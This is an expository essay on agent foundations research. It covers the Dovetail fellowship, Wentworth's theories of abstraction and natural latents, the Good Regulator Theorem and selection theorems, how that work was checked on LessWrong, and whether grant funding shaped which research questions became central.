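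Altair described the fellowship in *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025). He received 14 applications and accepted three people: José Pedro Faustino, an undergraduate in São Paulo; Dalcy Ku, an undergraduate at Harvard; and Daniel C, a master's student in applied mathematics in London. Harwood joined them automatically from the camp. By mid-February Altair had paid the four fellows about $24,000 for roughly 1,000 hours of research.

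They wrote four posts explaining existing research, two with small original results and two setting out ideas they had not yet made mathematical. They wrote no papers, which Altair thought was because they did not yet have results worth putting in one. Comparable projects at the camp and PIBBSS had led to papers, but he thought most of those projects involved training a small model and running an experiment. A team can often write up an experiment even if the result is unexpected, whereas a failed attempt at a theorem usually gives them much less to report.

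He also blamed himself in part. Other people had produced the kind of result he wanted in three months, but he had not produced one in three years of research. He had let all four fellows choose different projects, which made it hard for them to help each other and for him to follow their work. He had also encouraged them to write good explanations, which take a long time, because writing an explanation is a good way to learn a subject and he thought most research was badly explained.

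Altair concluded that it takes about three months to prepare someone for this kind of research. He extended the fellowship by four months, which the grant could cover because the fellows had worked fewer hours than he had planned.

### Ruling out a lookup table

The fellows' central question was whether a system that behaves like an agent is likely to contain the parts of one, such as a model of the world and a way of searching for plans. The question came from earlier agent foundations research. Scott Garrabrant wrote a short post on it in 2019, according to Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, and Wentworth made it better known with *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) and a bounty for progress.

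The obvious counterexample is a lookup table. A machine could behave exactly like an agent, without planning, by storing the right action for every situation it might meet. In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025), Harwood worked out when an observer can be sure that a machine is not doing this.

He imagined a sealed box that takes in a string of bits and returns another. So far, its answers have matched those of some function f. The program inside may calculate f or look up the answers in a table. Nobody can tell which from the answers alone, because a big enough table can copy any finite set of them. But a table needs a new row for each new input, while a program that calculates f stays the same length. An observer who knows the program's length can therefore rule out a table after enough tests.

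Harwood calculated how short a table could possibly be. After N tests, it must contain N inputs and N outputs, or 2N entries. The table can save space by replacing each string with a shorter code, as long as the program can translate the codes back. Suppose string i appears nᵢ times and its code is lᵢ bits long. The entries then take up

L = Σ nᵢlᵢ bits.

The codes cannot all be very short, because the program has to tell where one ends and the next begins. A standard result, the Kraft–McMillan inequality, sets the limit:

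Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1.

The shortest table allowed by this limit uses codes of length lᵢ = log₂(2N/nᵢ), so the most common strings have the shortest codes. Its total length is

L_min = Σ nᵢ log₂(2N/nᵢ).

If all the strings are different, this equals 2N log₂(2N). Harwood's example is a function that adds 1,000 zeros to the end of its input. Suppose the observer tries 512 inputs, none of which ends in 1,000 zeros. The table then has 1,024 different entries of at least 10 bits each, or at least 10,240 bits in total. If the program in the box is only 10,000 bits long and gets every answer right, it cannot be a lookup table. A real table would be even longer, since it would also need code to search and translate the entries.

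The minimum depends on which inputs are tested. If all 512 inputs led to the same output, that output could be encoded in one bit, and the minimum would fall to 5,632 bits. An observer who wants to rule out a table quickly should therefore pick inputs with varied outputs.

Harwood called this a very weak selection theorem. Good performance and a limit on the program's length together imply something about its internal structure, but only that it is not a lookup table. The program may not even calculate f, since it could calculate another function that agrees with f on every input tested.

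Several readers thought the line between calculating and looking up was too blurred to be useful. Most real programs do some of both. Harwood gave the example of a program that calculates the last digit of a number and then looks up that digit's square in a ten-row table. He counted this as calculating the function, because the program has a fixed length and works for every input. A reader pointed out that ruling out tables anywhere inside a program would depend on the number of different outputs, and Harwood agreed.

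Another reader asked why anyone should care how a box produces its answers if the answers are the same. Harwood replied that they would eventually differ, because a finite table, unlike a program that calculates the function, has no right answer for an input it doesn't contain. Two AI systems could perform equally well in training, one by calculating good actions and the other by looking them up, and then behave very differently in new situations. The reader accepted this but thought it was almost always more important to know which calculation a system uses. That criticism is fair, since a researcher who has ruled out a lookup table still knows very little about whether the system has goals.

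### Other results, and the later fellowships

The fellows' other research mostly concerned whether a successful system must contain a model of its surroundings. *Our Writings*, Dovetail's list of its posts, includes these:

- a version of the Good Regulator Theorem, a 1970 result usually summarised as saying that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it, for a controller with imperfect knowledge
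- Faustino's two-part explanation of the Internal Model Principle, a similar idea from control theory
- Dalcy's summary and detailed proof of a theorem that agents able to cope with many changes in their environment must have learned what causes what
- dialogues on ontology identification, the problem of finding the concepts a system uses

Harwood took up the Good Regulator Theorem because Wentworth suggested that one version of it might lead to problems of embedded agency. It did not, but Harwood was content to have settled a small open question.

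One of the group's posts on the list disagrees with Wentworth, arguing that the natural abstraction hypothesis is false. Its author thought that two minds use the same abstractions almost entirely because the minds are similar, and that the world they describe has little to do with it. This goes well beyond the doubts Wentworth had admitted in 2022.

Dovetail later won a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In its call for a new fellowship, Dovetail (2025) offered 10 weeks' work at a rate of £36,000 a year, with the chance to stay for a full year. Harwood and Altair planned to lead four to six people and said that 10 weeks was too short to get results on most of their questions. They used the time partly as a trial. The suggested projects included Wentworth and Lorell's April prize problem about natural latents, which a fellow could have worked on for a salary.

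Six of the fellows who began that winter introduced themselves on LessWrong. Robert Adragna was studying the natural abstraction hypothesis directly, including what it assumes about the world and how to test it. Margot Stakenborg, who had a background in physics and philosophy, was studying when neural networks represent the world much as people do. The other four worked on world models, rewards and simple mathematical models of agents. Dovetail advertised another 10-week fellowship for summer 2026, this time open only to UK residents, according to *Research Fellowship (2026)* (2026).

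## What the work produced and how it was checked

Dovetail's fellows were studying a theory that had already gone through two main versions. In 2021 Wentworth proved a theorem about information that travels a long way. By 2023 he had moved on to natural latents, which he and David Lorell later used to work out when two observers can translate between their concepts. He published nearly all of this on LessWrong, which has no formal peer review, so checking depended on readers who volunteered.

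### The Telephone Theorem

In the game of telephone, players whisper a message from one to the next, and it usually arrives as nonsense. *The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) treated the physical world as a long game of telephone. A toaster's heat, for example, reaches a distant thermometer through many layers of air, each of which affects only the next.

Call the original message M₀ and the later ones M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. The theorem requires them to form a Markov chain, which means that each message depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) measures, in bits, how much the nth message reveals about the original, and it has to be finite at the start. No player can add information about the original that the previous player failed to pass on, so

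I(M₀; M₁) ≥ I(M₀; M₂) ≥ I(M₀; M₃) ≥ … ≥ 0.

A sequence that never rises and cannot go below zero must approach some limit, so each step far along the chain loses almost nothing. By then, either all the information about the original has disappeared or the remainder passes from player to player almost perfectly.

Wentworth then asked what could carry information without losing any of it. Leon Lang, who later worked on a critique of the theory as a MATS scholar, spelled out the key step for variables with finitely many values in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. In a Markov chain,

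I(M₀; M₁) − I(M₀; M₂) = I(M₀; M₁ | M₂).

The right-hand side is what M₁ would still reveal about the original to someone who already knew M₂. If the step from M₁ to M₂ loses nothing, this is zero, and it follows that

P(M₀ | m₁) = P(M₀ | m₂)

for every pair of messages m₁ and m₂ that can occur together. Someone who hears either message draws exactly the same conclusion about the original. The two messages therefore share a quantity that is always equal in both, and this quantity carries all the surviving information. Wentworth calls such an equality a deterministic constraint. In the party game, the length of the message would be one if every player kept it the same. In a sealed box of gas, the total energy is one.

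The constraint can be imperfect at any particular step, as long as it becomes exact in the limit. Wentworth's example is a piece of string. Someone cuts two copies of it, each with a small random error in length, and throws the original away. They then cut two copies of each copy, and so on. No string is exactly as long as its parent, but the average length of a generation changes less and less, because the errors in a large batch mostly cancel. If each cut has an error with standard deviation σ, the nth generation adds σ²/2ⁿ to the variance of the average. However many generations there are, the total stays below

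σ²(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = σ².

The average of a late generation is therefore at least as good a guide to the original length as a single first-generation copy.

Wentworth concluded that most human abstractions are estimates of quantities like these. One reader praised the post as a great theorem that had stayed with them for a year, while another found the mathematics close to a tautology. To predict M₀ from Mₙ, you only need the probabilities that Mₙ gives for M₀, and in the long run these probabilities stop changing. The theorem gives no method for finding a familiar quantity, such as temperature or volume, that predicts M₀ as well as these probabilities do. It also concerns predictions about one fixed thing, M₀, whereas people use a concept like "tree" to predict many different things.

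### Natural latents and a biased coin

A researcher applying the Telephone Theorem has to choose the layers that information passes through, and different choices can give different abstractions. Wentworth's *The Lightcone Theorem* (May 2023) proposed a replacement for the Telephone Theorem as the foundation of his theory. Natural latents require only a system with at least two parts, without a chain of layers.

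A latent variable is a quantity that appears in someone's model but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent variable Λ natural over two parts X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

Once Λ is known, in other words, the parts are independent. The second is redundancy:

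Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

for some functions f₁ and f₂, so that anyone can work out Λ from either part alone. Each condition is easy to meet without the other. A complete description of both parts satisfies mediation but is no summary at all, and a constant satisfies redundancy but contains no information. A variable that meets both conditions contains everything the two parts have in common and nothing else.

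Suppose Carol has a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability p, and she considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. Given p, the two batches are independent, so p satisfies mediation exactly. The share of heads in either batch is an estimate of p with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/1000),

which is never more than about 0.016. Carol can therefore learn the bias to within about 0.016 from either batch. She never learns its exact value, so p is a natural latent only in the looser, stochastic sense.

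The paper uses the stricter, deterministic definition, in which each part fixes the variable almost completely. Its worked example therefore concerns the median of a batch, which depends only on whether heads or tails came up more often. The paper measures uncertainty as entropy in bits, and the toss of a fair coin has one bit. Seeing the second batch leaves, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. Most of this comes from the roughly 6% of possible coins with p within about 0.03 of one half, where the majority could easily go either way.

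The median is therefore approximately redundant, but unlike the bias, it does not satisfy mediation. If the first batch contains 900 heads, the second will probably contain about 900 too, and "mostly heads" is too vague to account for this. Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that any variable that makes the parts independent, such as the bias, also determines every variable that someone could compute from each part alone, such as the median.

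The exact case has a short proof when the variables take a finite number of values. Let R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) be the redundant variable, let Λ be the mediator, and suppose Λ has some value λ. Given λ, the two parts are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. For any possible value r,

P(R = r | λ) = P(f₁(X₁) = r and f₂(X₂) = r | λ)

= P(f₁(X₁) = r | λ) × P(f₂(X₂) = r | λ)

= P(R = r | λ)².

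The only numbers equal to their own squares are 0 and 1. The probabilities of all the values of R add up to 1, so exactly one value has probability 1 and the rest have probability 0. Anyone who knows λ therefore knows R.

In practice both conditions usually hold only approximately. The theorem then becomes

H(R | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂),

where H(R | Λ) is the uncertainty about R that remains once Λ is known. The first term on the right measures the failure of mediation, and the other two measure the failure of redundancy. For Carol's coin, the first term is zero. The first batch fixes its own median exactly, so the second term is also zero, and the third is 0.058 bits. If Carol knew the bias, she would on average have at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median. Wentworth and Lorell first give a bound of about 0.12 bits, because their general formula counts the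 larger redundancy error twice, and leave the tighter figure as an exercise.

### When two minds can translate

Wentworth and Lorell apply this theorem to two observers, Alice and Bob, who each build a model of the same surroundings. Their models may contain very different latent variables. Alice wants to be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his turns out to be, so that someone who knew Bob's variable could calculate hers. The paper assumes that:

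- Alice and Bob divide their observations into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂
- they assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂
- in each person's model, that person's latent variable makes X₁ and X₂ independent

Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable is a natural latent. If it is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's is a mediator, so the first theorem applies. Conversely, if Alice has her guarantee, her variable is a function of whatever latent variable Bob uses. Bob can use X₁ itself, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ as well, which makes it redundant.

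Temperature is the paper's standard example. Measuring any reasonably large chunk of a gas at equilibrium gives almost the same temperature, and distant chunks are nearly independent once the temperature is known. So an alien physicist whose model explained the connection between those chunks would have to track something from which a human could calculate the temperature.

Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity always has the same value in both variables and the variables are otherwise independent. The same sort of constraint carries information in the Telephone Theorem. Even with natural latents, Alice and Bob would have to discover which of their words refer to which latents.

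The assumption of equal predictions is harder to satisfy. The guarantee survives small errors in mediation and redundancy, but Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged in the forum discussion that it can fail when the two observers' predictions differ slightly. One reader had hoped the guarantee would cover a superintelligence in any area where it predicts only a little better than people do. Wentworth and Lorell thought a version of the theory based on the length of computer programs could avoid the problem, but another reader was not convinced. Wentworth and Lorell also warned that anyone trying to apply the results directly to language models was probably very confused. The paper is an advance on the informal hypothesis because it replaces "many minds converge" with conditions that someone can check, but nobody has yet shown that an AI and a person meet them.

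Its acknowledgements list the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so this result can be traced directly to the grants.

### What a good regulator has to remember

Wentworth's best-known selection theorem repairs an older result. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) studied regulators, devices that keep something steady, such as thermostats. They claimed that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates, meaning roughly that the two have the same structure.

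Wentworth wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that Conant and Ashby's original paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" on a mathematics paper. In their proof, the regulator sees the exact state of the system and acts to make the outcome as predictable as possible. If it sometimes caused one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, it could make outcomes more predictable by always causing whichever of the two is more common overall. The best regulator therefore produces a single outcome in each state. If several actions lead to that outcome, the simplest regulator always picks the same one, so its action is a function of the state. Conant and Ashby call this a model, but a device that only copied its input to its output would also meet that definition.

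Wentworth first gave the regulator partial evidence, X, about the state, S, instead of perfect knowledge, and had it maximise expected utility. If two pieces of evidence lead to the same probabilities for S, the regulator faces the same decision and might as well act the same way in both cases. It therefore behaves as if it had worked out P(S | X), the probabilities of the possible states given the evidence, though it need not actually have done so.

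To get a stronger conclusion, he gave the regulator a memory. The regulator receives the evidence X and stores a summary M. Later it receives more information, Y, which determines what sort of decision it faces, and it chooses an action using only M and Y. Similarly, a nurse might read a patient's test results at night and leave a short note for a doctor, who finds out in the morning which treatments are available. The nurse doesn't know what the doctor will need to decide, so the note has to cover every possibility.

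Wentworth's theorem has four conditions:

- the regulator always makes the choice with the highest expected utility
- information arrives in at least two stages, and the regulator has to keep what it learned in the first
- it stores as little information as it can while still choosing perfectly
- whenever two pieces of evidence lead to different probabilities for S, some later Y would make the best choices differ

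It follows that, for any two pieces of evidence x and x′,

M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(S | x) = P(S | x′).

If the probabilities are the same, the best choice will be the same whatever happens later, and storing any difference between x and x′ would waste memory. If the probabilities differ, some later decision will depend on the difference, so the regulator must have stored it. The memory therefore contains the probabilities of the possible states and nothing else, although it could encode them in any way. (The proof also assumes there is only one best way to act, mainly to keep it short.)

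This deserves the name "model" much more than Conant and Ashby's result does. But no real animal or AI system chooses perfectly or uses the smallest possible memory, and Wentworth did not work out how much of the conclusion holds if the conditions are met only roughly. One reader wanted him to turn the post into a paper and publicise it more widely. Others continued the work. For example, Alfred Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends a simpler version of the theorem to outcomes that depend partly on chance.

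The post also reached academic researchers. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), a paper for an artificial life conference, credits earlier blog posts, including Wentworth's, with noticing that Conant and Ashby had not proved the claim in their title. The paper takes a different approach, in which an outside observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings.

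### Agents that make mistakes

Five years after Wentworth's repair, Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved selection theorems for agents that are good but not perfect. The paper appeared at an academic conference, the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Nayebi assumes only that an agent's regret, the gap between its performance and the best possible, is low on average over a range of tasks. The agent may act partly at random and see only part of its environment, and Nayebi does not assume that it contains a model.

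Nayebi reduces prediction to a series of bets with two options. Suppose an agent earns one point for correctly predicting whether a lever will open a door, and the lever works 90% of the time. On average, "yes" earns 0.9 points and "no" earns 0.1, a margin of 0.8. An agent that says "no" with probability q loses 0.8q points on average. More generally, if every bet has a margin of at least γ and the agent's average regret is δ, the average probability of choosing the worse option satisfies

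q ≤ δ/γ.

Under this inequality, the simplest of its kind, an agent with an average regret of 0.02 and margins of at least 0.4, for example, can choose badly at most 5% of the time. An agent that does well on enough such bets must distinguish situations that lead to different results. An experimenter could work out roughly what probabilities the agent's choices imply by offering bets at various odds.

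Nayebi shows that when an agent can see the whole state of its environment, its choices approximately reveal the probability of each next state after each possible action, which amounts to a world model. An agent that sees only part of the state also needs a memory that works like a set of beliefs, because two histories can look identical now and still lead to different futures. Agents that face a mixture of tasks need lasting internal variables to track their current situation, which Nayebi compares to basic functions of emotion. If the tasks divide into separate blocks, the information inside the agent has to be modular as well. In 2021, Wentworth had wanted a selection theorem to explain that outcome.

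Wentworth's theorem describes exactly what a perfect regulator keeps in memory, while Nayebi's results apply to agents that people could build and test. Nayebi's results still concern what information an agent must have, not how it stores or computes that information. A large enough lookup table could place all the right bets on a finite set of tasks, so the results don't solve the problem that Dovetail's fellows studied.

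### Review by readers

Anyone can comment on a new LessWrong post, and comments often arrive within days. The site also holds an annual review of posts at least a year old. Users write assessments and vote, and the site features the top fifty or so. The review identifies posts that readers still value, but voters don't have to check the proofs in a post before voting for it.

The most thorough check of Wentworth's early theory came in March 2023 with *Natural Abstractions*, by Chan, Lang and Jenner. They reconstructed the theory from a long series of posts, interviewed Wentworth and showed him a draft. Lang did his share of the work in the MATS winter programme, which trained people in Wentworth's methods and helped pay for this critique of his results.

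"Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques" separated two ideas that readers often confused: that many minds learn similar abstractions, and that abstractions consist of information that many parts of a system contain redundantly. It divided these into nine smaller claims and gave full proofs of two theorems that Wentworth had only sketched. One was the Telephone Theorem. The other concerns large systems whose parts interact only with a few neighbours. If a short summary captures everything such a system reveals about its underlying parameters, most of the system must follow a distribution from the exponential family, a mathematically convenient group that includes the normal distribution.

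Wentworth had hoped to use this second theorem to show that abstractions are easy to represent. He told the three that his proof of the connection was wrong and that he now thought there was an 80% chance the statement itself was false.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also found several gaps, including that the theory measured information without considering how hard it is to use. Some functions scramble a message in a way that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, even though the scrambled version contains exactly the same information as the original. If an AI's concepts were related to human ones in this way, they would be the same under the theory, but people would be unable to understand them.

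The definitions also depended on how someone divides a system into variables. In one example, two particles are always on the same side of a line. If a physicist describes each particle by its position, either position reveals which side both are on, so the description contains redundant information. Physicists also describe such pairs by their centre of mass and the distance between the particles, which removes the redundancy.

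A third problem was that the theorems applied only at infinite distances. The speed of a turning gear is useful to someone standing a few feet away but makes no difference in another galaxy. Most concepts that people care about are local in the same way, so a theorem about the infinite limit leaves them out.

No theorem had yet shown that different minds converge, that natural abstractions are distinct from one another, or that they are much simpler than the systems they describe. Wentworth had once called this last claim basically proven. Chan, Lang and Jenner thought people should judge the main claims by intuition, examples and experiments, and not treat the theorems as significant evidence.

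They were equally critical of his methods. He stated his results too loosely for others to disprove, seldom discussed related academic research, and had run no major experiments on a hypothesis he considered mainly empirical. In April, September and December 2021, he had expected to run some soon. In one post, he had skipped technical details, hoping a mathematician would tidy them up later. Nobody had, and after about a year and a half the two theorems still lacked complete proofs.

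### Wentworth's replies

Wentworth accepted much of this criticism. He agreed that the theory lacked an account of how minds represent abstractions and said he had spent the previous month on that question. He also agreed with the point about infinite limits and admitted he had been overexcited when he called the claim about simplicity basically proven.

He disagreed about the choice of variables. He argued that the world's own structure offers a way to divide it up, because physical causes act locally, and that no animal's senses combine the states of five distant places into one signal. One of the critics replied that a centre of mass combines the positions of many particles and is still a reasonable description. The 2025 paper doesn't settle the argument, because it assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on the two parts.

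They also disagreed about rigour. Wentworth thought it was a mistake to formalise an idea before finding the right definitions. In his view, academic incentives push researchers to make their work easy to defend, even if that makes it somewhat harder to find out what is true. He had written sketches at the level of detail he expected to survive in the final theory. The critic sympathised, but thought more precision would help Wentworth get to the truth faster. The critic also expected that most of the work of extending the results to finite systems remained, while Wentworth's posts suggested that a large part of the theory was finished.

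Wentworth later conceded that the critic's instincts might have been better than his, because the finite case had turned out harder than he expected. Natural latents eventually solved the finite case but not the problem of scrambled information, since the 2025 guarantee ensures that a translation exists but not that anyone can compute it. A reviewer in LessWrong's annual review made the related point that a claim about what all minds learn needs a theory of learning, including how much data and computation each abstraction requires.

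### Soares's review

Nate Soares published a review in the same month. He had come up with much the same research idea at MIRI some years earlier, and he questioned Wentworth at length, including on a trip that airline problems stretched to about 36 hours. He considered the other critique better overall, but his own review describes more clearly what it was like to test the theory in conversation.

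One of Soares's objections was to Wentworth's argument that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents because they can pass up a guaranteed gain. Suppose an alien offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and then another in which Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1. Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second, even though the two deals together would leave each of them $2 better off. Soares replied that two sensible people would accept both deals and settle up between themselves, or agree in advance to do so. Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation, after Soares had tried several times to explain the point.

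Soares also tried to understand Wentworth's theorem about redundant information by working through small examples. He found that it required infinitely many variables and that its result was not the limit of any similar result for finite systems. He wanted a theory that could explain concepts like "window", but there are only finitely many windows. He noted that physicists often use mathematics that works well for real systems but breaks down at infinity, whereas Wentworth's theorem worked only at infinity.

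Soares's third objection was to the theorem about convenient distributions. Wentworth thought the theorem mostly depended on showing that little information survives over long distances. Soares pointed out that it also assumes someone can briefly summarise the relevance of local observations, which is most of what the theory was supposed to explain. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems".

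Soares remained enthusiastic about Wentworth's general direction and intuitions, but he was exasperated that Wentworth seemed to present suggestive mathematics as if it supported much broader claims, and he asked him to be more careful. Another commenter, who asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two, had never felt misled and had always understood the mathematics to be tentative. Wentworth replied that he had spoken with Soares when he was most confident in his results, partly because he had not yet absorbed Soares's objections, but he doubted that this fully explained their different impressions.

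Both reviews found real faults, and Wentworth responded to them openly. But they appeared more than a year after many of the posts they criticised, when he had already received three grants and was partway through the $180,000 stipend. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers therefore made those funding decisions without them.

The next serious error was found faster. Wentworth and Lorell's proof that a stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one relied on an earlier result, which they had proved by ignoring a small term in an approximation. Harwood and Jeremy Gillen noticed that in some cases the term does not shrink, and found a counterexample in which one error was more than ten times the size of the errors that were supposed to limit it. Wentworth and Lorell had also seen similar numbers but dismissed them as rounding errors. After checking the counterexample, they estimated a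 more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory, and they posted their attempts at a repair as they worked.

### What the move to papers gained

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, argues that AI safety researchers have built a publishing system with its own funders, training programmes and forums. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports much of this system. According to the article, research in a small, close-knit community gets too little scrutiny from outsiders and tends to cluster around a few ideas. Academics who specialise in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods. Chan, Lang and Jenner had made a similar complaint about Wentworth, whose theory overlaps with established research on compressing information.

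The article also includes the best argument for publishing on forums. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science is often poor because reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some have a chatbot do the review. Discussions on LessWrong can be quicker, more detailed and more generous.

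Speed is a much weaker reason to publish on a forum for a theory of abstraction than for tests on the latest AI model. Waiting three months for a conference would have made little difference to Wentworth, given that the Telephone Theorem went six times as long without a full proof. The complaint about reviewers is more persuasive. A referee with a few unpaid hours might well have missed the error that Harwood and Gillen took about 20 hours to find. Lang had a MATS place and Harwood a government grant while they did their checking, and having paid time probably mattered more than whether the work had appeared on a forum or in a journal.

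Wentworth and Lorell moved to papers gradually. They first wrote up natural latents for the proceedings of ILIAD, an alignment theory conference, and later called that version mediocre because it used stochastic latents and needed an awkward caveat throughout. In a draft dated March 2025, they asked when one agent's latents could be "faithfully expressed" in terms of another's. By September, they were asking when one agent's latents are a function of the other's, which is a precise condition. They rewrote the paper because they thought they had proved that the stricter definition lost no generality. That proof was flawed. The flaw did not affect the paper's theorems, but for almost a year nobody knew how many stochastic latents the theorems covered.

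The paper put the definitions, assumptions and error bounds in one place, and readers used them immediately. One noticed that the diagram for the translation theorem left out two conditions stated in the text, including the requirement that the guarantee hold for every possible Bob. Another asked whether redundancy over only some of the parts would be enough, and Wentworth and Lorell confirmed that it would, as long as there were at least two. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a second proof of the first theorem in a few lines of standard information theory, so readers can check the theorem without learning Wentworth and Lorell's diagrams. Chan, Lang and Jenner had expected this benefit from more precise statements.

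The paper did less to solve the problem of insularity. Wentworth and Lorell released it as a preprint, which requires no peer review, and the people who corrected it were mostly LessWrong readers. David Krueger, an AI professor quoted in the article, once said that among the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding academic venues was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. That was still largely true for natural latents in 2025, since nearly all of the idea's best critics had come from LessWrong.

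## Did the funding and training decide which questions became central?

Abstraction is now one of the main subjects in agent foundations. Researchers may have settled on it because it was the right problem, but it may also have suited the people who awarded grants and fellowship places.

If funding and training made abstraction central, then under different rules for the same money, researchers in agent foundations would mostly have studied something else. This could have happened in three ways:

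- funders wanted research on abstraction and paid for it ahead of other subjects
- funders backed people whose ability they could judge, and the subject came with the people
- short grants and fellowships rewarded problems that yield visible results quickly

Different funding practices would leave different evidence. A funder that favours one subject turns down good applicants who study something else, while one that backs particular researchers keeps funding them when they change subject. If short grants reward quick results, researchers will tend to leave hard problems even when the funder has no preferred subject.

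### How central is abstraction?

The 2025 *Shallow Review*, a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 1 to 10 full-time people work on natural abstractions. It names Wentworth, Lorell, Sam Eisenstat and Paul Colognese. MATS's organisers had put the whole field at about 500 technical researchers, which would make the share 0.2% to 2%. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) used an earlier estimate of 300 and called it generous. With that figure, the share would still be at most 3.3%, so abstraction is central only to a small group of theorists.

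The *Shallow Review* also lists eight papers, posts and talks on the subject, only one of which is by Wentworth and Lorell. Another is a paper by four machine learning researchers on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that different AI models come to represent the world in similar ways. A third, on comparing how people and machines represent things, has 33 authors, many of them at universities. So plenty of researchers who never needed a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund work on the general question of whether different minds share concepts. Small grants are more likely to have affected which mathematical approach to that question became popular among alignment theorists.

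### Did funders choose the topic?

Wentworth was writing about abstraction before his first grant, and he proposed the subject himself. A fund can still shape a field by choosing which proposals to accept, but while the Long-Term Future Fund was supporting work on abstraction, it also paid for research on decision theory, goal-directedness, modularity and the mathematics of learning. From January 2022 to April 2023, about three-quarters of its spending on foundational theory went to people other than Wentworth.

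Some funders choose topics. The British government's AI Security Institute publishes research questions for its Alignment Project. One group of questions concerns the phases a neural network may pass through in training. The institute wants to know which large-scale measurements distinguish the phases, which training conditions lead to each one, and whether developers could monitor and control them. It also suggests measurements from singular learning theory. An applicant with a different idea has a reason to adapt it to the list. The Long-Term Future Fund's early calls asked for much less, such as a few months' work on an open problem.

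There is better evidence that large funders affected the rest of the field. Ngo, in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), recalls that Open Philanthropy and other groups pushed alignment researchers to express their ideas in terms that machine learning researchers already used. Ngo did this too, and now considers it a significant mistake. One of his examples is "goal misgeneralization", used for a system that learns a different goal from the one its developers intended. The phrase implies that there was a correct way to generalise from the training examples, which the system missed. Ngo thinks the real problem is that nobody has a clear definition of correct generalisation.

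Open Philanthropy's doubts about agent foundations went back further. One of its staff had estimated a roughly 25% chance that MIRI's research on agent design would prove applicable, and thought that training AI systems to reason the way people do was probably more promising. Such views may well have kept the subject small. But Open Philanthropy was also a major donor to the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers spent some of the money on theorists. The managers made their own decisions, so a researcher could benefit from Open Philanthropy's money without convincing its staff.

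### Did funders choose people they could judge?

The fund's own explanations fit this account much better. Habryka justified Wentworth's first grant by citing other researchers' opinion of him, and Hubinger would have supported Wentworth whatever the project. The fund also kept paying Alexander Turner after he left agent foundations for experiments on trained models, which a funder that mainly wanted a particular subject would probably not have done.

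Vanessa Kosoy also worked on foundational theory but chose a different problem. Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* describes her as an independent researcher supported by MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund. Her learning-theoretic agenda uses the mathematics of learning to study what safe and reliable AI would require. Petillo introduces it with questions such as what it means to have goals or to understand something, and writes that people who discuss these questions informally tend to end up comparing intuitions.

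Habryka could not follow most of Kosoy's research and relied on references. So a manager did not need to be able to judge an applicant's writing directly, as long as they trusted someone who could.

There is no sign that the money changed Kosoy's questions. She kept working on the mathematical theory of learning rather than switching to a subject with quicker experiments. Two years of support from the fund and MIRI together gave her more security than Wentworth had, which may have helped her stay with such a slow programme.

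Kosoy and Wentworth ran separate programmes on money from the same fund, which suggests that its managers weren't steering theorists towards abstraction. But both had supporters at MIRI, and the referees there may have preferred problems they recognised. Someone with an equally good idea that made no sense to MIRI's researchers would have had more trouble finding a referee. Kosoy has criticised MIRI for being something of an echo chamber and engaging too little with earlier research.

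The rejected applications would help settle this, but the fund did not publish them. If many of the rejected theorists had strong records and no connection with MIRI, the choice of referees probably affected the choice of questions as well. It probably didn't if most of them had weak proposals.

### The postmortem

In December 2024, Wentworth published *The Field of AI Alignment*, which he called a postmortem. He argued that researchers get drawn into easy problems even when nobody intends it. The post begins with the old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers are doing the same thing.

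He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each enter a fellowship or get a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, realises she has made no progress and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge the answer. He gets small but tangible results, so he stays and his funders keep paying him.

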